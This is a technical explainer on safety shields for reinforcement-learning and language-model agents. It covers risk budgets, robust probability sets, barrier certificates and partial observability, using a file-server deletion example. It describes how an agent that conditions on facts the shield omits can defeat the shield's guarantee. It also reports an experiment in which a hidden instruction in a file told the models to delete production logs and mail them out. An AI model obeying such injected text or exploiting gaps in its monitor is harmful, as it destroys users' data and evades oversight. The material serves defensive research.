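The shield permits the proposal if the inequality holds, and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions. In the three-state example, the right-hand side is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. A risky first action adds $0.19-0.1=0.09$ to the sum, so the shield permits it. A risky second action would then add another $0.9\times 0.09=0.081$, bringing the sum to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. If the first action was safe, a risky second action adds 0.09 and the shield permits it.

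These answers are right only because the example has a single path on which no harm occurs. In the example with two disks, a deletion on disk A adds $0.5\times 1=0.5$ to the probability of harm, which is just within the limit, and a deletion on disk B adds the same amount. The shield permits both, so the agent is certain to cause harm. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along each path would be consistent with some safe policy.

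The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent does as much damage as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst available ones, and permits a risky action only once this credit is large enough:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big)\ \ge\ V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the same quantities for an agent that seeks harm. The agent in the three-state example needs a credit of $0.271-0.2=0.071$. A risky first action earns no credit, so the shield blocks it, even if the agent would have acted safely afterwards. A safe first action earns $0.271-0.19=0.081$, and after that the agent may take the second risk. In the two-disk example, the shield blocks both deletions.

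This shield keeps every policy within the limit. Write $R^\pi(h)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ causes harm after history $h$, and let $G(h)=V_{\max}(s)-R^\pi(h)$ be the gap between the worst case and the policy's actual risk. The proof relies on the Markov property to show that this gap is never negative, since memory cannot raise the worst case in an MDP. Because $R^\pi(h)$ is the average of its values one step later, the credit for a choice equals the gap now minus the average gap one step later. When these credits are added along a path, each later gap cancels against part of the average subtracted just before it, so the total credit is at most $G(s_0)=V_{\max}(s_0)-R^\pi(s_0)$. If the total credit reaches $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$, then $R^\pi(s_0)$ is at most $\nu$.

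The policy may use its whole history in this argument. But the environment's transition probabilities must match the table $P(s'\mid s,a)$ even given the full transcript. Otherwise, the gap could be negative and the credits would be wrong.

### Dividing the risk in advance

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these two extremes. A saturated shield keeps every policy it permits within the limit, and permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. One permits deletion on disk A but never on disk B, and another does the reverse. A third lets the agent delete on each disk with probability up to one half. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. There are usually many, so a designer has to choose which branches to allow the risk on.

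Without a general algorithm for computing such a shield, researchers can approximate one from logs. The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through recorded pairs of histories and proposed actions. For each pair, it calculates the worst-case risk if the shield also permitted that action after that history, and adds the permission only if the risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless permission granted early can use up allowed risk that a more useful one needs.

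The shield can also add permissions while the agent is running, but only between episodes. Suppose it updated during an episode, starting from a shield that forbids both deletions. If the server assigns disk A and the agent proposes to delete, permitting this raises the worst-case risk to only 0.5, so the update permits it. If the server assigns disk B, the update permits deletion there by the same calculation. Each shield is safe on its own, yet the agent deletes on whichever disk it gets and causes harm with probability 1. Updating between episodes avoids this because the permissions are fixed before the server assigns a disk. The drawback is that the shield blocks a new proposal the first time the agent makes it.

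### How much do these shields permit in practice?

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks with between 15 and about 87,000 states. One was a drone delivery task with 1,859 states. An agent trained only for reward caused harm there in 24% of 50-step episodes. With the limit at 20%, the shields gave these results:

| Shield | Probability of harm | Proposals permitted |
|---|---|---|
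| None | 24.0% | all |
| Classical, pessimistic or $\delta$-shield | 0% | 20.7% |
| $\delta$-shield with a fixed margin | 24.0% | about all |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | about all |
| Built from logs in advance | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from logs between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs, using only the current state | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The two shields built from logs that use the full history used most or all of the permitted risk and allowed about three times as many proposals as the classical shield. The log-based shield that uses only the current state allowed barely more than the classical shield. The optimistic shield, which has no safety guarantee, let the reward-trained agent cause harm in 59% of episodes on the largest task, with the same 20% limit.

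A shield that used the full history did not always permit more than one that used only the current state. On a battery management task with a 20% limit, the full-history shield permitted 90.8% of proposals and the current-state shield 92.4%. The results on the drone task with an agent that acts at random are more worrying. Even with a million logged steps, the full-history shield permitted only 72.2% of proposals, the same as the classical shield, while the current-state shield permitted 81.2%. A random agent produces so many different histories that a permission for one rarely applies again. A log-based shield for a language-model agent will have the same problem, because the agent's transcripts almost never repeat.

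Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since even the slowest shield handled about 700 proposals per second. But all these calculations need a complete and correct table of transition probabilities, which is a harder requirement to meet.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compress the relevant part of the history into one number, the remaining risk budget $b$. The shield state is the pair $(s,b)$, and an episode starts with $b=\nu$. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action and also announces a budget $b'(s')$ for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

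$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b'(s')\le b\qquad\text{and}\qquad b'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'.$$

Under the first condition, the average of the new budgets may not exceed the old one. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. It equals 1 in an unsafe state, so the agent needs a budget of 1 to enter one. If $\beta(s')$ were below the true minimum, the agent could arrive in a state with less budget than even the safest behaviour needs. The usual iterative calculation approaches the minimum from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that approaches it from both sides.

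In the three-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. A risky first action requires $0.1\times 1+0.9\,b'\le 0.2$, so the budget $b'$ for the second state is at most 0.111. A risky action there needs a budget of at least 0.19, so the agent cannot take it with certainty, but it may take it with probability up to about 12%. After a safe first action, the agent still has the full 0.2 and may take the second risk, so the remaining budget is enough to distinguish the two histories.

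The safety proof is an induction like the one for the worst case in an MDP. Let $R_n^\pi(h)$ be the probability of harm within $n$ steps, as before, with the announced budgets now part of the history. Suppose this probability never exceeds the remaining budget when $n-1$ steps are left. Then

$$R_n^\pi(h)=\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_{n-1}^\pi(h,a,s')\ \le\ \sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b'(s')\ \le\ b.$$

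As in the earlier proof, the first equality uses the Markov property. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the theorem for policies that depend only on the pair $(s,b)$, but the induction above works without this restriction.

They also prove that the best policy behind this shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP if $\beta$ is exact. Any safe policy can pass the shield by announcing its true probabilities of harm as budgets. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent is giving the shield more information. With the two disks, the agent must announce budgets for A and B that average at most 0.5 before it learns which disk it will get. An agent that wants to delete on disk A assigns A a budget of 1 and B a budget of 0, so it can't delete if it gets B instead.

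A language-model agent that outputs only commands doesn't announce how to divide the budget, so someone would have to add a component that divides it. The safety proof would still hold, since it covers any division that meets the two conditions, but a poor division would block safe behaviour. The optimality result uses the Markov property again, because it relies on there being a best policy that depends only on the pair $(s,b)$.

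In experiments with limits between 0.1% and 5%, agents trained with this shield stayed within the limit throughout training. One task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. Two standard methods that enforce the limit through the learning algorithm instead of a shield also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. The shield slowed learning where the safe route was much harder to find than the dangerous one.

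### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

All these shields rely on exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each row of the table with a set of possible distributions, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The agent still announces budgets, but their average under the worst distribution in the set must stay within the current budget. The paper proves that every policy that meets this condition, including policies that randomise and use the whole history, keeps the probability of breaking the safety rule within the limit.

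In this proof, an adversary can pick the distribution based on everything that has happened so far, so the environment doesn't have to be Markov. If the backup tool succeeds 95% of the time on an empty disk and 85% on a crowded one, the guarantee holds for a shield that ignores disk usage, as long as its set covers every success rate from 85% to 95%. This condition is considerably weaker than requiring one fixed number to be right after every history.

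The sets usually come from samples. Suppose a script on the file server runs a backup and then immediately deletes the directory, and it loses the data in 10 of 100 trials. The paper uses a standard confidence interval for proportions, which at the 95% level gives a range of 4.9% to 17.6% for the true risk. With a budget of 15%, the shield blocks the script. After 10,000 trials with 1,000 losses, the upper end falls to 10.6%, and the shield permits the script. A guarantee for the whole table requires all its intervals to be correct at once, so each has to be wider than these single intervals.

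Sampling cannot show that an event is impossible. If the clean-up job never ran in 1,000 trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as 0.37%, and over a long run the shield would have to treat loss as nearly certain. The paper therefore assumes either that engineers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has a probability of at least a known minimum. A clean-up job that runs once a year could easily fall below that minimum.

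The paper tested these shields on variants of three tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required level of safety whenever there was enough data to build one, but small samples were not enough on a slippery version of Pac-Man. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward, but they frequently broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, which is too few to measure violation rates of a few percent precisely, so the support for the robust shields comes mainly from the proof.

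The proof requires intervals that contain the true probabilities. The method for calculating these intervals assumes that all samples for a state and action come from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee still depends on the Markov property. Suppose the shield state omits disk usage, and the script loses the data exactly when the disk is nearly full. The disk was nearly full in a tenth of the 10,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 10.6% on the probability of data loss. An agent that has read the disk usage in its transcript can run the script only when the disk is nearly full, and so lose the data every time.

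## What if the shield's state leaves out part of the history?

Suppose the file server's shield records whether the directory is present and whether a backup has been confirmed, but not whether the agent has edited any files since then. Deleting the directory is harmless if the agent has edited nothing. After an edit, the backup is out of date, and only an automatic sync to a second disk can save the new versions. The sync works half of the time, so a deletion after an edit loses data with probability 0.5.

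Suppose an engineer uses logs to estimate the risk that *delete* loses data. In 98% of the logged deletions, the agent had edited nothing and no data was lost. In the other 2%, the agent had edited something, and half of those deletions lost data. The estimated risk is therefore $0.98\times 0+0.02\times 0.5=0.01$, and a shield with a risk budget of 2% permits the deletion. A different agent behind the same shield deletes only after it has edited something, so it loses data in half of its deletions, fifty times the estimated rate.

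More logs of the same kind would only narrow the estimate around 1%. The new agent bases its choice on a fact that the shield's state leaves out, like the disk usage in the previous section.

To see this in general, write $Q(z'\mid h,a)$ for the true probability that the shield state becomes $z'$ when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$. As the logs grow, the estimate for shield state $z$ and action $a$ approaches a weighted average,

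$$\hat P(z'\mid z,a)\;\to\sum_{h:\,\sigma(h)=z} w(h\mid z,a)\,Q(z'\mid h,a),$$

where $w(h\mid z,a)$ is the share of logged visits to $(z,a)$ that came with history $h$. The server determines $Q$, but the logged agent determines the weights. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about grouping states in general: one grouping allows many different abstract MDPs, depending on how the modeller weights the states in each group. Learning algorithms inherit the problem. Sinha and Mahajan analyse Q-learning on a summary that lacks the Markov property, and their result refers to the long-run distribution of the policy that gathers the data.

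A summary can therefore be good enough for one agent but useless for another. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately looks for summaries that preserve the task performance of one fixed agent. For an agent that always deletes straight after a backup, "confirmed" would be such a summary, but a shield that has to work for any agent needs a more detailed one.

### Listing outcomes or averaging them

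A classical shield built on the same two facts avoids this failure because its abstraction lists everything that can follow an action. For *delete* with a confirmed backup, a correct list contains both "gone, data safe" and "data lost", because each can happen after some history with that shield state. The safety proof for classical shields requires only that the next state is on the list, so it still holds. The shield blocks the deletion, and no agent can exploit the missing fact. The average risk of 1% offers no such protection, since the actual risk after any history in the example is either 0 or 50%.

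But the classical shield also blocks the 98% of deletions that were harmless. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) study this trade-off for agents built on language models. Their harness is a program that receives each proposal from the language model and decides what to execute. They compare a full model, in which the possible proposals depend on the history, with a merged model that keeps only the physical state and allows every proposal that could occur in that state. They prove that anything certified as safe in the merged model is also safe in the full model. But the merged model may certify much less, and in one of their examples it certifies nothing.

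In that example, an agent is in one of two physical states and has one of two memories. With the first memory it proposes command $a_L$, which is harmless in state 0 and disastrous in state 1. With the second it proposes $a_R$, which has the opposite effects. The harness can only execute the command it receives. An agent in state 0 with the first memory is safe forever, and so is one in state 1 with the second. If the modeller leaves the memory out of the state, either command could arrive in either physical state, so neither physical state can be certified as safe.

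Zhong and Zhu also show when merging histories preserves the shield's safety guarantee. For each state and proposed action, there must be a single response that is safe after every history merged into that state. The file server meets this condition because blocking *delete* is safe whether or not the agent has edited anything. Always blocking it keeps the guarantee but prevents the agent from finishing its task.

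Their experiments had the same outcome. A language model proposed record updates, and the harness had to send each one to whichever of several backends was currently authoritative. In each condition, the model's proposals stayed within the assumed set in 428 of 450 episodes. The full harness completed all 428 tasks without a violation. Without status information about the backends, the harness still had no violations, but it could only hold the updates back, so it completed none of the tasks.

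*Stateful CARS* (2026), a method for keeping a language-model agent within a policy, may rule out a continuation for a given summary of the history only if that continuation is invalid after every reachable history with that summary. A shield, by contrast, may permit an action only if the action is acceptable after every such history.

### Sets of probabilities that cover every history

Between a single average and a bare list of outcomes lie the sets of probabilities that robust shields use. For each shield state $z$ and action $a$, let $C(z,a)$ be a set of distributions over the next shield state. The requirement is that the true distribution always lies in the set:

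$$Q(\cdot\mid h,a)\in C(\sigma(h),a)\quad\text{for every reachable history } h \text{ and permitted action } a.$$

$Q$ may vary with the history as long as it stays inside the set. Assume also that the shield state records whether harm has occurred. The worst case then follows from a recursion known as robust dynamic programming. Set $\bar V_n(z)=1$ in unsafe states and $\bar V_0(z)=0$ in all others. For the remaining states, with $D(z)$ the actions that the shield permits,

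$$\bar V_n(z)=\max_{a\in D(z)}\ \max_{q\in C(z,a)}\ \sum_{z'}q(z')\,\bar V_{n-1}(z').$$

The claim is that $R_n^\pi(h)$, the probability of harm within $n$ steps after history $h$, is at most $\bar V_n(\sigma(h))$ for every policy behind the shield. It holds for $n=0$. If it holds for $n-1$ steps, then

$$R_n^\pi(h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid h,a)\,R_{n-1}^\pi(h,a,o)\ \le\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{z'}Q(z'\mid h,a)\,\bar V_{n-1}(z')\ \le\ \bar V_n(\sigma(h)).$$

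The earlier proof for MDPs used the Markov property in its first equality. This proof doesn't use it, because its first equality conditions on the whole history and so holds for any process. Only the last inequality uses the requirement on the sets.

For the deletion with a confirmed backup, the set has to contain every loss probability from 0 to 0.5. The bound for one deletion is therefore 0.5, and a shield with a 2% budget blocks the deletion. If the sync worked 99% of the time, the set would run from 0 to 0.01. The shield would then permit one deletion, whereas a classical shield would still block it because a loss is possible. The average and the list are the two extremes of this construction, since an average is a set with one member and a list of outcomes amounts to the set of all distributions over those outcomes.

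The engineer can also add the missing fact to the shield state as one more bit, which an edit sets to 1 and a confirmed backup resets to 0. The bit separates deletions with no risk from those with a risk of 0.5, so the shield can permit the first kind and block the second.

Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, against any memoryless policy, the worst environment that picks its probabilities after seeing the entire history does exactly as much damage as the worst one that fixes them at the start. The result requires a separate set of allowed distributions for each state and action. A shielded agent may also have memory, but the agent and the environment can then be treated as one player who picks both the action and the distribution. That player faces an ordinary MDP on shield states, where memory can't raise the worst case.

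The environment here picks its distribution after the agent acts, as a file server does when it responds to a command. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise defines the adversary's history to include the current action.

The condition about separate sets matters when uncertainties are linked. Suppose the engineer knows that the sync is broken on exactly one of two disks, but not on which. A fixed environment can then cause losses on only one disk, but an environment that may choose again at every step can cause losses on both. The recursion calculates the risk for the second kind. Grand-Clément shows that links between sets have no effect in such an environment, and *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the same result for sets that are linked across states. The bound remains valid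 but is looser than the engineer's knowledge justifies.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states when a designer may merge two states in a model with such sets. The states must have the same labels, the same available actions and the same set of possible distributions over merged states. On the file server, "edited" and "not edited" fail the last condition, because one allows only a 50% risk and the other only a 0% risk. The designer could meet it by giving both states the full range of risks from 0% to 50%.

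### Certificates that rest on one inequality

The recursion needs a finite and reasonably short list of shield states. Control engineers, who often deal with infinitely many states, use a function that they call a barrier certificate. Let $B$ assign a non-negative number to each shield state and a number of at least 1 to every unsafe one. Suppose that, for some constant $c\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(Z_{t+1})\mid h_t,a\big]\le B(Z_t)+c$$

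for every reachable history $h_t$ and every action $a$ that the shield permits. A policy only averages over permitted actions, so the inequality also holds under any policy.

If $c=0$, the values $B(Z_t)$ form a supermartingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the whole past, is never above its current one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. This is because, if each run is stopped when it reaches 1, the average value still can't exceed $B(z_0)$, and the stopped runs have values of at least 1 while the others have values of at least 0. The probability of harm is therefore at most $B(z_0)$, with no time limit. If $c>0$, the same argument applied to $B(Z_t)+c(T-t)$ gives a bound of $B(z_0)+cT$ for $T$ steps.

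For example, suppose a deletion with a confirmed backup has at most a 0.5% chance of losing data, whatever happened before, and the shield allows four deletions per episode. The shield state includes the number $m$ of deletions left. Let $B=0.005\,m$ while the data is safe and $B=1$ once it is lost. After another deletion, the expected value of $B$ is at most $0.005+0.005\,(m-1)=0.005\,m$, so the inequality holds with $c=0$. The risk of losing data over the whole episode is at most $0.005\times 4=2\%$.

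The inequality conditions on the whole history up to the present step, so the proof doesn't need the Markov property. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) states its conditions in the same form. It also replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which uses limits on the size and variance of each change and often gives a tighter bound. According to the paper, the guarantee still applies when the distribution of disturbances changes, as long as those limits hold.

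However, the expected value must be conditioned on the history. With the unreliable sync from the start of this section, a deletion after an edit has an expected value of at least 0.5, far above the limit of 0.02 set by $B$. An engineer who checked the inequality only on average over the logs would find a loss rate of 1% and could pass the check by doubling $B$ to $0.01\,m$. The resulting certificate would give a risk bound of 4% for an agent that loses data in half of its deletions.

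*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces the method back to certificates for continuous-time systems, with the constant $c$ added later to cover limited periods. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves that such a function, together with its constants, gives an upper bound at every stage on the unsafe probability that the dynamic programming recursion would give. A certificate is therefore never tighter than the exact table, but the engineer doesn't have to compute the table. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that finding a suitable function can be difficult for nonlinear systems.

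### A certificate from an agent's logs

Both methods require a claim about every reachable history, but an engineer usually has only logs. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how much of that claim logs can support and which assumptions are needed for the rest.

They start with a map $\varphi$ that turns a transcript into the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. An engineer chooses the questions, such as whether the agent has write permission or is inside a protected directory. The answers together form the shield state. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the episode. The central assumption, abstract Markovness, is that some fixed table $P$ satisfies

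$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s'\mid h_t,a_t)=P(s'\mid \varphi(h_t),a_t)$$

for every history. This is the second of the two conditions for a sufficient statistic, with the predicates as the summary. Baheri and Wei also assume that harm is permanent, that HALT is always available and safe, and that the environment responds to a command in the same way whoever issued it.

For each state-action pair, the engineer must list the possible next states and then estimate their probabilities from the logs. The estimate uses exactly the first $n_0$ recorded outcomes for the pair, and the engineer must fix $n_0$ before looking at the data. Otherwise, the number of outcomes used could depend on the outcomes themselves, because the logs come from a running agent that might, for instance, stop using an action after its first bad result.

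The set for each pair contains all distributions over the listed outcomes whose $L_1$ distance from the estimate, the sum of the absolute differences, is at most

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $k\ge 2$ is the number of possible outcomes, $R$ is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that any of the sets is wrong. A pair with fewer than $n_0$ observations gets the set of all distributions over its listed outcomes, so a lack of data makes the shield stricter but never unsound. The guarantee breaks if the list omits a possible outcome.

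The robust recursion then gives a bound $\bar V_T$ for an episode of $T$ executed calls. Its inner maximum is easy to compute by moving $\beta/2$ of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the logs, the bound holds simultaneously for every controller behind the shield, including those that read the whole transcript, change over time and randomise. A developer can therefore replace the language model without collecting new logs or recalculating the bound.

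The developer may also choose the shield using the same logs. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound is within the budget. It favours removals that greatly reduce the risk but would hardly affect a goal-directed agent. It always succeeds, because a shield that permits only HALT has no risk.

The method produces a false certificate in the changed-files example. With 10,000 logged deletions, 100 losses, 20 uncertain pairs and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta\approx 0.037$ and the upper bound on the risk of a deletion is $0.01+0.018=2.8\%$. A shield with a 3% budget would permit the deletion, although the true worst case is 50%. The method wrongly assumes that "confirmed" determines what a deletion does.

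Without abstract Markovness, Baheri and Wei's confidence sets still contain the average of the distributions that the logged agent encountered, which in the example is the misleading 1%. This follows from their proof, which uses how far each outcome deviates from its expected value given the past. These deviations tend to cancel out even when the outcomes are dependent and have different distributions. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) had already used a similar argument to study how well an agent can learn from grouped states.

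### The surcharge for a state that is almost Markov

Predicates rarely capture everything, so Baheri and Wei also allow a limited violation of the assumption. Let $\eta$ be the largest $L_1$ distance between the next-state distributions after any two reachable histories with the same predicates and the same action. Every controller behind the shield then satisfies

$$\text{risk within } T \text{ steps}\ \le\ \bar V_T+\tfrac12\,T\,\eta.$$

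The logged average is a mixture of distributions that all lie within $\eta$ of one another. A set with radius $\beta+\eta$ around the estimate therefore contains the true distribution after every history, so the proof for robust sets applies. Widening a set by $\eta$ lets at most another $\eta/2$ of the probability move to the worst outcome at each of the $T$ steps.

With only two outcomes, $\eta$ is twice the largest difference in risk, so the missing history adds $T$ times that difference to the bound. In the changed-files example, the distribution over "data safe" and "data lost" is $(1,0)$ without edits and $(0.5,0.5)$ after them, a distance of $0.5+0.5=1$. For a single deletion, this raises the bound by 0.5, from 2.8% to 52.8%, just above the true risk of 50%.

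For ten commands, the amount added to the bound is 5, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Recomputing the table with the wider sets gives a slightly better bound of $1-0.472^5\approx 98\%$, because an agent that starts with a confirmed backup and alternates between *delete* and *restore* can delete five times.

The term added to the risk bound is useful only for small deviations. To keep it to one percentage point over ten commands, $\eta$ must not exceed 0.002, so with two outcomes the risk may differ by at most 0.1 percentage points between histories. Over a thousand commands, the limit would be 0.001 percentage points. The added term can therefore cover only minor influences, and any fact that changes the effect of a dangerous command has to be in the shield state.

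### Five shields and seven agents

Baheri and Wei first checked their method on a simulated grid whose probabilities they knew. From 12,000 logged episodes, they built a shield with a risk budget of 10% and a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the certificate was valid but loose. They repeated the procedure with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two log sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certificate or the budget. Using only the first $n_0$ outcomes, the shield forbade 50.5% of the relevant state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

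The second test used a small file system with the commands *read*, *chmod* (which changes permissions), *write*, *delete*, *send* and HALT. The agent's task was to make an authorised change to a production directory after reading a confirmation. It could cause harm either by giving itself access to production before the confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that did neither, so they contained no examples of harm.

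Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and ran an adversarial agent behind each:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian, at 95% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

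A competent agent completed the task in 99% of episodes with each of the five shields. The first shield fails because it treats any event missing from the logs as impossible. The robust shield blocks the dangerous commands even with no record of harm, because the engineer's list of possible outcomes includes harm and the logs don't rule it out. The robust shield needs data only from normal operation, but the engineer must have thought of the hazard.

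In the third test, language models controlled the file system. They read the full transcript but not the predicates, and answered with the name of one command. The shield was still the one built from the scripted agent's logs. When it blocked a command, the surrounding program prompted the model again, and after four blocked commands in a row the program ended the episode. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

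The seven agents were the scripted agent and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, each run at two randomness settings. Without the shield, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% across agents. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the shielded harm rate is therefore below 2% for each agent and below 0.29% on average across them.

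The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, caused harm only when attacked, and 31 of the 39 attacks worked. The shield blocked only the injected deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. With randomness turned off, the shield raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. Without the shield, this model changed permissions before it had the confirmation. After a refusal, it obtained the confirmation first. The smallest model, also with randomness turned off, always started with the forbidden *chmod* and never succeeded, but all its episodes ended safely.

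These results support the claim that one shield can serve very different agents, including agents that an attacker has compromised. They provide little evidence about whether predicates can make a realistic environment Markov, because Baheri and Wei designed the sandbox themselves and its six commands limited the models to actions the engineer had listed. A full command line allows unlisted actions, such as the deletion script described earlier.

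### A test that can refute the assumption but not confirm it

Some violations of abstract Markovness can be detected from logs. Baheri and Wei's test checks whether the next shield state depends on the previous one given the current state and action, which it should not if the Markov property holds. The test found no dependence in any of the 160 state-action pairs with enough data on the grid, or in any of 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate for the confirmation, the test found dependence in 4 of 7 pairs.

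A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the test covers only situations that appear in the logs and looks back only one step. Suppose the logged agent on the file server always lists the directory just before it deletes anything. The shield state before every deletion is then "confirmed", whether or not the agent edited files earlier, so the test has nothing to compare and misses the changed-files problem.

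Looking further back quickly leaves too little data for testing. When Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, no pair on the grid had enough observations for a test. In the file system without the confirmation predicate, the measured deviation rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the number of pairs that failed fell from four to two.

The measured deviation can't replace $\eta$ in the surcharge, because it compares only a few contexts from the logs, whereas $\eta$ is the maximum over all reachable histories. The engineer has to declare a value for $\eta$ and justify it from knowledge of the system. If the engineer adds a predicate because a test failed, Baheri and Wei advise using separate logs for the final certificate, since the guarantee doesn't cover predicates chosen from the same data.

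The program must also be able to determine from the transcript whether a new predicate holds. The transcript includes the agent's own edits, but may not include another user's edits to the same directory.

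## What if neither the agent nor the shield can see the true state?

Some facts never appear in the transcript, so the shield state can't include them, whatever predicates we choose. For example, if the backup tool also confirms one in five damaged copies, neither the agent nor the shield can tell whether a confirmed copy is intact.

A shield that cannot see the true state can track either a belief, which gives each hidden state a probability, or only the belief support, which is the set of hidden states that the history has not ruled out. Tracking the full belief lets the shield permit more actions, but it requires exact probabilities.

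### Updating a belief

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, write the standard update as follows. Let $T(o,q\mid q',a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $q'$ leads to state $q$ and produces observation $o$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief $b$ becomes

$$b_{a,o}(q)=\frac{\sum_{q'}b(q')\,T(o,q\mid q',a)}{\sum_{q''}\sum_{q'}b(q')\,T(o,q''\mid q',a)}.$$

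The numerator is the probability of arriving in $q$ and seeing $o$, and the denominator is the probability of seeing $o$ at all.

On the file server, let $x$ be the probability that no intact copy exists. A backup prints a confirmation with probability $0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.92$, whether or not an older copy exists. If there was no intact copy before, the probability is 0.02 that a confirmation appears and there is still no intact copy. A confirmation therefore changes $x$ to $0.02x/0.92=x/46$. Starting from $x=1$, three confirmations in a row lower $x$ to 2.2%, then 0.05%, then 0.001%. "Backup failed" leaves $x$ unchanged, because it means the newest copy is damaged and gives no information about older ones.

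If the model is correct, the belief is a sufficient statistic. It predicts the next observation as well as the full history does,

$$\Pr(o\mid h,a)=\sum_{q}b_h(q)\sum_{q'}T(o,q'\mid q,a),$$

and the update needs only the old belief and the newest step. The beliefs then form the states of an MDP, and the earlier proofs for MDPs apply to it. A shield that accepts a 1% risk for a single deletion would block it after one confirmation and permit it after two.

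The same calculation can be badly misleading if the model is wrong. Suppose one disk in ten is faulty and damages every copy, and a bug makes the tool confirm every backup on one in five of the faulty disks. On this server, as in the model, 92% of first backups print a confirmation, and one confirmation in 46 is false. But repeating the backup on this server gives the agent no new information. After three confirmations, the probability that every copy is damaged is 0.001% under the model, but the true probability is still 2.2%. An engineer whose logs had only one backup per episode could not have noticed the difference.

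The shield's belief also has to use everything the agent knows. If the agent can read a disk error log that the shield can't, it can delete only when the log shows two damaged copies. It then loses the data every time, even though the risk under the shield's belief is 0.05%. The unrecorded edits in the previous section cause the same problem.

### Keeping only the list of possible states

The belief support avoids both problems by dropping the probabilities. If $B$ is the current set of possible states, then after action $a$ and observation $o$ it becomes

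$$B'=\{q:\ T(o,q\mid q',a)>0\ \text{ for some } q'\in B\}.$$

After a first confirmation, $B$ contains both "copy" and "no copy". A thousand more confirmations would not change $B$, because $46^{-1000}$ is still above zero. Deleting would lose the data if there is no copy, so the shield has to block *delete*.

The agent needs an observation that can rule out the bad state. We can give it a command, *test restore*, which unpacks the backup into a scratch directory, compares it with the original and prints "match" or "mismatch". We assume for now that the result is always right and that nothing damages a backup later.

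| Transcript so far | Probability of no intact copy | Possible states | *delete* |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100% | no copy | blocked |
| one confirmation | 2.2% | copy, no copy | blocked |
| two confirmations | 0.05% | copy, no copy | blocked |
| two confirmations, then "match" | 0% | copy | permitted |

If the test passes even one damaged copy in a million, "no copy" stays on the list of possible states permanently and the shield never permits the deletion. The same happens if a copy can decay between the test and the next command. A belief-support shield is therefore useful only if the engineer is willing to treat some events as impossible.

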